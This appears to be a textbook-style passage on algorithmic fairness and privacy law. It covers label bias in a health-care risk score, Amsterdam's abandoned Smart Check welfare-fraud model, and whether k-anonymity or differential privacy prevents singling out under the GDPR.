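Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of black patients among those selected. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as otherwise notably similar, but the patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model account for 41% more of the illness and 27% less of the spending. The lower spending share matters to a health system that also wants to control costs, although the share of avoidable costs is almost the same.

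The manufacturer, which had no part in the study, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients after the researchers contacted it. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result is encouraging but slightly circular, because the health part of the new label was itself based on chronic conditions, according to Chicago Booth, where one of the researchers worked. Laboratory results would have been a more independent check.

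### Eight tests of the score

A developer can check for this kind of problem without waiting for outside researchers. Jacobs and Wallach adapt a set of tests from the social sciences that apply to any measurement. One concerns reliability, or whether a measurement is repeatable, and seven concern validity. The table applies them to a score that is supposed to measure a patient's need for care.

| Test | Question | What it needs |
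|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the score stay the same while the need does? | Repeated scores for patients in stable health |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Some scores, and people who know the patients |
| Content validity | Does the measure include all of what makes up need, and nothing else? | A definition of need, and a list of what affects spending |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of need? | An established measure for the same patients |
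| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something other than need? | Data on need and on the other thing, such as access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict things related to need that the model didn't use? | Separate outcomes, such as laboratory results |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about need? | Earlier findings, and scores for the relevant groups |
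| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Records of decisions and their effects |

Retesting would probably have revealed little, because a patient who has trouble getting to a clinic this year is likely to have trouble next year, and the score would be too low both times. Retesting is better at catching erratic measurements. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

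The score would also have passed on face validity, since sicker people generally do cost more.

Checking content validity was the easiest way to find the problem, because it requires no patient data. Someone only had to ask why spending might differ between two equally ill people. Access to care is an obvious answer, and researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on black patients with the same needs. Content validity also covers the form of the relationship between spending and need. The developer had in effect assumed that an extra $1,000 of spending indicates the same extra need in everybody.

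A test of convergent validity could have given false reassurance. Cost and illness are highly correlated across the whole population, so the score would have agreed fairly well with a count of chronic conditions unless someone compared the two separately by race. Comparing the score with competing products would have been worse, because algorithms that share a mistaken target can agree with each other. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

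On discriminant validity, Jacobs and Wallach find it surprising that only 18% of the patients selected were black, given how much worse black Americans' health is. That figure isn't suspicious by itself, because black patients were only 12% of the sample. The $1,801 difference in spending between equally ill patients is much better evidence that the score measured something besides need.

The laboratory results are evidence about predictive validity. The algorithm used diagnoses as inputs but not blood pressure or blood sugar readings, and black patients had worse readings than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues also had to check that the programme hadn't changed these readings much. If it had, high-scoring patients might have looked healthier because the algorithm had got them help.

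The published averages are enough to check hypothesis validity in this case, though Jacobs and Wallach don't do so. It's well established that black Americans are in worse health than white Americans. The average black patient in the sample scored at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th. A researcher who treated the score as a measure of need would conclude that the two groups were about equally healthy.

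The enrolment figures are relevant to consequential validity because they show that the programme passed over sicker black patients in favour of healthier white ones. They don't show how much harm this did, which would require following the patients who missed out and estimating how much the programme would have helped them.

### Choosing among imperfect labels

The count of chronic conditions, used so far as the standard for judging cost, is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor diagnoses it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that clinicians' judgement and limited resources can affect diagnoses, so recorded differences between groups may not match actual differences in disease. Physical measurements can also be biased. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin,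 vary in accuracy between racial groups.

Avoidable costs have a different weakness, because poor access to care could raise them while lowering total spending. People who can't easily see a doctor may end up in an emergency department. Hospital readmissions, another common target, also depend on access. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four models that predict readmissions and concluded that all four measure health-care use and could underestimate risk for people who face barriers to care.

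No label here measures need directly, but some are better than others for a given purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programmes don't reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. This is a reason to use avoidable costs or conditions that flare up as the label instead of total cost. A health system that mainly wanted to forecast its budget could reasonably predict total cost.

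The direction in which a proxy is likely to be wrong also matters. Suppose doctors record only 90% of black patients' conditions and all of white patients'. The 4.8 recorded conditions at the threshold would then mean about 5.3 actual ones, so the true gap would be larger than the study found. To erase the gap, the records would have to miss about a fifth of white patients' conditions and none of black patients', which is hard to believe given what is known about access to care. The count of chronic conditions can therefore be a flawed measure and still be good evidence against the cost label. In a commentary on causal models of fairness, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend this sort of sensitivity check for anything the data don't contain.

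The racial make-up of the selected group is less useful for choosing a label. The share of black patients ranges from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on the label, so the choice matters a great deal, but the range doesn't show which percentage is right. A developer who picked the label that gave the highest share would have no more reason to think that the label measured need.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes a metric called AEquity to guide the choice of label, based on how readily a model learns to predict a label within each group. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed between black and white patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions. The high-risk result agrees with the 2019 study and suggests the metric could give developers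 an early warning. Among lower-risk patients, however, the racial differences in the metric were significant in every comparison. A label can also be equally easy to learn in two groups and still understate the needs of one.

The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies it in the same care management case. Developers normally add an input if it makes predictions more accurate. Suppose a developer adds the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic. If people who live far away get less care, this will improve the prediction of spending. But it will also lower the scores of distant patients who are just as ill as those nearby, making the score a worse guide to need.

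### American health-discrimination rules after 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the term includes tools for assessing risk and eligibility, so the rule seems to cover the algorithm in the study.

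The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify any tool whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it.

Checking inputs is easy but is a poor way to find a problem like this one, because the algorithm didn't use race. It did use age and sex, so on a literal reading of the rule, a hospital would still have had to identify it and address its risk of discrimination, including racial discrimination. Removing age and sex would take the algorithm outside the duty to identify tools without addressing the cause of the racial gap. The general ban on discrimination would apply with or without those inputs. DLA Piper (2024) criticizes the rule more broadly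 for not directly addressing implicit bias, which accounts for much of the bias in medical AI.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that expanded the definition of sex discrimination. HHS (2026) notified health organisations of the ruling in June 2026. The decision concerned gender identity and appears to leave the duties on decision tools in place.

A change to HHS's regulations under Title VI, the civil-rights law for federally funded programmes, matters more here. In July 2026 HHS removed the regulations' ban on practices with a disparate impact, as part of the wider federal retreat from the doctrine. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period. Patients had depended on the government to enforce the ban because they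 have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. In a case like this one, there would be little other evidence of intent, because the developer left race out of the inputs, predicted cost as the rest of the industry did, and helped look for a remedy once it learned of the problem.

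LeadingAge notes that the July change applies only to Title VI, so the duties in the Section 1557 rule remain. But Section 1557 defines racial discrimination by reference to Title VI. It is therefore uncertain whether a hospital could still violate Section 1557 by using a tool with an unintended racial effect.

A hospital can still choose a better label. HHS objects to pressure on hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The simulated swaps would sort patients this way, but a model that predicts illness instead of spending applies the same rule to every patient and has a medical justification.

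## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

The health-care algorithm was in wide use before outside researchers found its racial bias. Amsterdam tried to find such problems in advance. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The city picked a definition of fairness, found that the model violated it, corrected the model, and ran a live pilot in 2023. The correction worked on past applications, but in the pilot the model was biased against different groups, and the city abandoned it.

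Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of the figures come from a companion piece, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run and received only totals for each group. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the overall results were similar.

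### Earlier Dutch scandals

The Dutch tax administration's childcare-benefits model, which counted citizenship as a risk factor, was part of a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. The government resigned over it in 2021. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting possible welfare fraud. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that the court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Comparing error rates would not have revealed this legal problem.

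Amsterdam was one of more than a hundred municipalities that used a spreadsheet called the Fraud Scorecard, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. The scorecard's risk factors included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, which Lighthouse Reports found to be biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. The city admitted that it had never tested the model for these biases.

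More than half of the investigations of applications under Amsterdam's existing process found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city hoped to use Smart Check to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought that up to 125 people would avoid debt collection.

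### The model and its training data

Smart Check scored each application using 15 pieces of information, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Staff still decided whether to grant the benefit.

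The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. It admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had applied it too readily to non-Dutch applicants, the model and any test based on the same labels would share their bias. Arrest records raised a similar problem in the COMPAS dispute.

The training data also contained only people already chosen for investigation. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with.

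### Choosing who bears the mistakes

Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness metrics for the original model.

| Metric | What it measures in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False-positive rate | Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
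| False-positive share | Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

By the false discovery rate, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. By the other three it was harder on non-Dutch ones.

The city decided to equalise the false-positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) also recommends looking at false positives whenever a model's intervention hurts people. It adds that the false-positive share can be calculated without knowing how many unflagged applications contained errors, which a city rarely finds out.

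(The handbook is less reliable on other metrics. It gives the formula for precision under the name of equalised odds, and it says that American law treats a selection ratio below 80% as discrimination.)

The chosen metric permits a disparity that is easy to overlook. If $p$ is the share of a group labelled investigation-worthy, then

$$\text{false-positive share} = (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

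The figures in the table imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false-positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the non-Dutch false-positive rate would have been about 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged, even though the model satisfied the city's definition of fairness.

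Spreading the burden evenly across whole groups is still a reasonable aim, but the result depends on $p$, which in turn depends on the caseworkers' labels. Satisfying the metric also would not have settled a claim of indirect discrimination. A Dutch report from March 2026, *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure where quantitative methods overlap with the legal test.

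### Bias before launch, and reweighting

The city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in what it called a pre-pilot. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

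The team tried to correct the bias by nationality with a technique called reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. In a common version, a record from group $g$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. Each of the 40 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, so both sets count as 50 people. Among applicants without the label, the 60 Western ones get a weight of 0.83 and the 40 non-Western ones 1.25. Nationality and the label are now unrelated in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that correlate with nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

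After reweighting, the false-positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But reweighting changes the training data rather than the decisions, so it can't guarantee equal false-positive shares among future applicants. It also doesn't correct wrong labels. The gap in the false discovery rate also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, because a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once.

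### The live pilot

The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. (The city says it started in April, while Lighthouse Reports says June.) This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and it flagged more people overall than the city had intended. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 cut-off was too low, which is plausible because more than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

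It isn't clear why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones in ways the weights didn't account for. Staff may also have judged flagged applications differently once their decisions had consequences, which would change the number of false positives even if the model behaved as before.

Some of the gap could be chance. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women (invented figures), the relative gap would be about 22%. With no underlying difference between men and women, a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time. If both error rates were twice as high, the relative gap would be the same, but chance would be a much less convincing explanation. In a summary on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

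These questions needed a field pilot, which shows whether a correction still works for new applicants, how many cases go to investigators at a given cut-off, and what staff do with the flags. Stored records describe only past applicants, and Amsterdam's training set included only those who had already aroused suspicion. The pre-pilot improved on this by using ordinary applications, but they were still past applications.

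During the pilot, staff had little reason to investigate applications that the model passed, so the pilot was a poor way to find out what the model missed. Investigating a random sample of those applications would have helped, but it would also have bothered more people who had done nothing wrong.

### Compared with caseworkers

The city had also measured bias in its existing process, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The original model had the opposite bias, but the reweighted model used in the pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers.

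Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased in the pilot, while the chance that a flagged application was worth investigating hardly changed. If so, needless investigations must have increased. According to the city's summary, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their code and the group totals.

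Neither account is based on a clean comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with earlier results. The joint article says a person was to review the same applications in parallel. If the city had kept up a parallel review, it could have distinguished a change in the model from a change in the applicants.

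### The people outside the metric

The city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false-positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. In the pilot, the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children, so the city hadn't noticed. This was an odd omission after the childcare-benefits scandal and the Fraud Scorecard's use of parenthood.

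Adding parents to the list would have solved only part of the problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. For example, in four groups of 100 people, a model might wrongly flag 20 Western men, 10 Western women, 10 non-Western men and 20 non-Western women. The total would be 30 for men, for women, for Western applicants and for non-Western applicants. Yet non-Western women would be twice as likely as non-Western men to face a needless investigation.

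The city's handbook warns about this, but a small pilot is unlikely to detect it. Five yes-or-no characteristics create 32 combinations, so 1,600 applications would average 50 per combination. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, each comparison would depend on about five people.

### An objection that no metric addressed

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, had opposed Smart Check from the start. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

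Some of the council's criticisms concerned the design, such as the use of age as a risk factor, and the city removed age and some other variables. But the council also thought it disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it worried about the lack of democratic control. The 3% figure covers only fraud, while Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes. Still, the city couldn't answer the objection about proportionality by equalising error rates, because a model that wrongly flags 40% of every group meets the city's definition of fairness just as well as one that wrongly flags 1%.

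The council the city consulted could influence which variables the model used, but it couldn't veto the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, and the city went ahead. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have won the Participation Council's support and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right, but that doesn't address the complaint about proportionality. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in such systems and didn't change their basic rejection of them. Evidently, objections like the council's aren't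 limited to a few activists.

Organisations still disagree about whether governments should profile welfare recipients. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public-sector systems, would allow it under strict conditions. Amnesty International, which published *Automating Suspicion* (2026), wants a ban on government risk profiling and wants public bodies to stop using it in the meantime, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*.

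### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but they couldn't say for certain that it didn't discriminate. In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot that month. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024.

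The city argues that its process worked, since it tested the system and stopped it when the results were poor. De Koning said the city wanted to "see if it was going to work" instead of insisting that it must. This defence has considerable merit. Smart Check's pilot lasted a few months, compared with six years for the childcare scandal, and Amsterdam gave journalists access that other cities had refused.

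The defence is weaker as a reply to the Participation Council, which had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did. By the time it stopped, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and had investigated real applicants because of a model that it then judged unfit to use. The city learned things about the model's accuracy and bias from the pilot that it couldn't have known in March 2022, but it didn't need the pilot to decide whether the profiling was proportionate.

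Stopping the model also meant relying on caseworkers again, who had biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

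## Singling out under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which kept Amsterdam from giving journalists its applicants' records, doesn't apply to anonymous data. An organisation that makes its records anonymous can publish them, sell them or keep them for ever without breaching the GDPR, though other laws may still apply. Whether the GDPR covers a set of records therefore depends on what counts as anonymous.

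Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for privacy, including k-anonymity and differential privacy. In 2014, an official European body concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, and that differential privacy may not. In 2020, two computer scientists used a mathematical definition of singling out to argue nearly the opposite.

### What the law means by singling out

The GDPR defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, one of its explanatory notes, deciding whether someone is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) points out that the regulation doesn't define this term or use it anywhere else.

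They looked for the meaning of "singling out" in the opinions of the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of European data protection regulators until 2018. In a 2007 opinion, the Working Party wrote that a person is identified when someone can distinguish them from everyone else in a group. A description such as "the man wearing a black suit" can do this without a name if only one man in the group is wearing one. A name isn't always enough. A very common surname may pick out one pupil in a classroom but won't pick out one person in a whole country.

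The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) describes singling out as the possibility of isolating records that identify an individual in a dataset. It cites a study of 15 months of location records for 1.5 million people, with the names removed. Four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of the people.

The opinion lists two other risks. Linkability is the ability to connect two records about the same person or group, and inference is the ability to deduce something about a person from other information. An effective technique has to prevent all three.

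### K-anonymity and differential privacy

A publisher makes a table k-anonymous by deleting identifying details or replacing them with broader ones until every record matches at least k−1 others on those details. The Working Party gives this example, which is 2-anonymous if we count year of birth, sex and postcode as the identifying details.

| Record | Diagnosis | Born | Sex | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
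| 1 | High cholesterol | 1957 | Male | 750* |
| 2 | High cholesterol | 1957 | Male | 750* |
| 3 | Heart attack | 1957 | Male | 750* |
| 4 | Heart attack | 1964 | Male | 750* |
| 5 | Heart attack | 1964 | Male | 750* |

If you know that your neighbour is in the table and was born in 1957, you can't tell which of three records is his. If he was born in 1964, you can't tell which of two records is his, but you know he had a heart attack because both records list one. K-anonymity therefore doesn't prevent inference, as the opinion acknowledges.

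Another weakness of the table is that only one record belongs to a man born in 1957 who had a heart attack. Cohen and Nissim test a stricter version of k-anonymity, which would fix this by requiring records to match in every column, including the diagnosis.

Differential privacy is a property of the process that produces a release, not of the released data. The process adds random noise, for example to a count of patients, so that the result hardly depends on any one person. Let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A process $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

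$$\Pr[M(\mathbf{x}) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\mathbf{x}') \in S] + \delta.$$

If $\delta = 0$, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and by at most about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but usually requires more noise, and $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census.

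### The 2014 verdicts

The Working Party summarised its conclusions in a table that asks whether each risk remains. These are three of its rows.

| Technique | Is singling out still a risk? | Is linkability? | Is inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |

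It reasons that under k-anonymity, nobody should be able to single out one person, because k people share the same attributes. It accepts that differential privacy with well-chosen rules should also prevent singling out if the release contains only statistics, but warns that an attacker could combine the answers to many questions.

It also says that differentially private results remain personal data as long as the organisation keeps the original records. This is an odd reason to treat the two techniques differently, because the publisher of a k-anonymous table can keep the original records too.

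The opinion warns that no technique meets all three criteria with certainty, and it recommends deciding case by case. But a company that wanted to publish a k-anonymous table could still point to an official "No" in the singling-out column.

### Isolating someone by luck

Cohen and Nissim start with an attacker who sees a release and then writes a predicate, a test that each person's record passes or fails, such as "is a woman born in 1972." The predicate isolates someone if exactly one record in the original dataset passes. They use the original dataset because a release may be a chart or a set of averages, with no individual records to test.

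The obvious rule would be that a release must never let an attacker isolate anyone. But no release can meet this rule, because an attacker can often isolate someone without seeing any data. Suppose a dataset contains 365 random people, and the attacker guesses that exactly one was born on 15 March. Ignoring leap years and seasonal differences in births, the probability of being right is

$$365 \times \frac{1}{365} \times \left(1-\frac{1}{365}\right)^{364} \approx 37\%.$$

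The same trick works about equally well for a dataset of any size $n$, as long as the attacker can think of a test that about one person in $n$ passes. The attacker would do just as well if the publisher released nothing, so the trick's success doesn't measure the quality of the anonymisation.

Requiring instead that an attacker succeed no more than 37% of the time would be too weak. A process that published somebody's complete record 20% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would pass. So would a process that let an attacker isolate someone 10% of the time with the predicate "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist". Hardly anyone fits this description, so 10% is far too often to be luck.

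The baseline therefore has to depend on how specific the predicate is. If a share $w$ of the population passes the test, which Cohen and Nissim call the predicate's weight, then the chance of isolating someone among $n$ random people is

$$B(n,w) = n\,w\,(1-w)^{n-1}.$$

| Predicate | Weight | Chance of isolating one of 365 people |
|---|---|---|
| Born in March | about 1 in 12 | almost zero |
| Born on 15 March | 1 in 365 | 37% |
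| Born on 15 March and left-handed | about 1 in 3,650 | 9% |
| Something true of one person in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% |

An attacker "predicate singles out" a person by isolating them significantly more often than this baseline allows. A process is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can use its output to do so. For the very specific predicates that matter most, the condition is roughly

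$$\Pr[\text{the attacker isolates someone with a predicate of weight at most } w] \leq B(n,w) + \delta,$$

where $w$ and $\delta$ are negligible, meaning that they shrink faster than any power of $1/n$ as the dataset grows. The full definition also covers very common predicates, although Cohen and Nissim aren't sure what an attacker would gain from those.

### Why differential privacy passes

An attacker singles someone out by finding a description that fits one person in the dataset but almost nobody in the population. Statisticians would call this overfitting, and differential privacy limits it.

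Take one person in the dataset, and suppose we replace their record with a random stranger's before running the process. The attacker now has no information about the original person, so a predicate of weight $w$ fits that person with probability $w$. Differential privacy guarantees that using the real record instead changes the probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. The predicate therefore fits the person with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}w + \delta$. Isolating someone requires the predicate to fit at least one of the $n$ people, so

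$$\Pr[\text{success}] \leq n\,(e^{\varepsilon}w + \delta).$$

When $w$ is tiny, the baseline is about $nw$. With a differentially private release, the attacker's chance is therefore at most about $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the baseline, plus $n\delta$.

In a dataset of 100,000 people, the baseline for a predicate that one person in 500 million passes is 0.02%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the attacker's chance is at most about 0.05%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the upper limit is 440%, which doesn't constrain the attacker at all. The theorem holds for any fixed $\varepsilon$ as datasets grow and predicates become more specific, but an organisation with one dataset needs to check the actual numbers, because using differential privacy doesn't by itself guarantee a meaningful limit.

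Differential privacy isn't necessary for this kind of security. An exact count, such as the number of left-handed people in the dataset, isn't differentially private because it contains no noise. But a count for $n$ people has only $n+1$ possible values, so an attacker who hasn't seen it can guess it at random with probability $1/(n+1)$. Seeing the count therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of singling someone out by at most $n+1$, and a negligible chance remains negligible.

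### Why k-anonymity fails

An attacker can learn from a k-anonymous table that a certain description fits at least k people in the dataset, and usually how many. If the table is detailed enough to be useful, the description may fit almost nobody outside the dataset.

Suppose that one group in a 5-anonymous table of 100,000 people consists of five women born between 1970 and 1975, who live in the same few streets and share an unusual medical history. One person in 100 million fits this description. The original records contain full dates of birth, which the publisher has replaced with ranges of years. The attacker adds a condition that about one person in five meets, such as being born in the first six days of a month. The probability that exactly one of the five women meets it is

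$$5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 41\%.$$

The combined predicate fits one person in 500 million, so the baseline is again 0.02%. The attacker's chance is about 2,000 times the baseline, compared with at most 2.7 times under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$. For larger groups, the attacker's chance falls towards 37%, so raising k from 5 to 50 would hardly help if the published descriptions stayed just as specific.

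In general, the attacker's chance is about 37% of $\eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability that the software publishes a sufficiently specific description. Rich data make this likely. Suppose that each record contains 1,000 random yes-or-no answers, and the software groups people in fives and deletes every answer on which the five disagree. On average about 62 answers survive, and only one person in roughly five quintillion would match all of them. (The formula in Cohen and Nissim gives half as many surviving answers, because it counts only one of the two ways in which people can agree. This doesn't affect the argument.)

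If a table reports only sex and decade of birth, $\eta$ is close to zero and the attack fails. The result is that k-anonymity doesn't guarantee protection against singling out, but that doesn't mean every k-anonymous table is unsafe.

Some k-anonymous releases protect people much less than the one in the example. A program might sort the records, divide them into groups and publish the lowest and highest record in each group as the ends of a range. Each end is then a real person's record, which an attacker can copy. Cohen and Nissim say their results also apply to l-diversity and t-closeness, two extensions of k-anonymity that the Working Party likewise considered safe against singling out.

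### Safe releases that fail together

One exact count is secure against predicate singling out, but a few dozen may not be. In the dataset of 365 people, an attacker first asks how many were born on 15 March. If the answer is one, the attacker asks how many people with that birthday are left-handed, how many own a car, and so on. Each answer is one or zero, and together they reveal the person's record. Thirty such questions can give a description that fits about one person in a billion, even without the birthday.

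Refusing to publish small counts doesn't solve this. The attacker can ask how many people are women, and then how many are either women or left-handed people born on 15 March. If the person with that birthday is a man, the difference between the two answers is the hidden count.

Two releases that are each secure can fail when combined. In one contrived example, a process generates a secret key from half of the dataset and publishes the key. A second process generates the same key and publishes the last person's record encrypted with it. Either release on its own looks like random noise, but anyone who has both can read the record.

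Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness to the same degree. Two releases with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each are, at worst, equivalent to one with $\varepsilon = 1$, so an organisation can keep a running total. (The Working Party was right that somebody has to keep track of the queries.)

Cohen and Nissim therefore recommend using their definition only to rule techniques out. A technique that fails it doesn't anonymise data reliably, but one that passes might still leak too much when an organisation publishes repeatedly. In *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) treat a regulation as a set of permitted processes and argue that, roughly, if it permits two processes separately, it should also permit their combination. They also argue that regulators should assess how a release depends on its input, not just the released data. K-anonymity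 can't satisfy this second principle by itself because it is a property of the finished table.

### From a theorem to a legal conclusion

A legal theorem is a mathematical result from which a conclusion about legal compliance follows, given a stated reading of the law. The one about k-anonymity has three premises:

1. A technique that makes personal data anonymous must prevent singling out.
2. A technique that prevents singling out must prevent predicate singling out.
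3. K-anonymity doesn't prevent predicate singling out.

If all three premises are true, k-anonymity isn't enough to make personal data anonymous. The third is a mathematical result, and anyone can check the proof. The first two are interpretations of the law, which a lawyer can dispute without following the proof.

The argument requires only a necessary condition for anonymity, not a definition of it. A technique that fails this condition doesn't provide anonymity, whatever else anonymity requires. Demographic parity couldn't support this kind of argument, because it isn't necessary for compliance.

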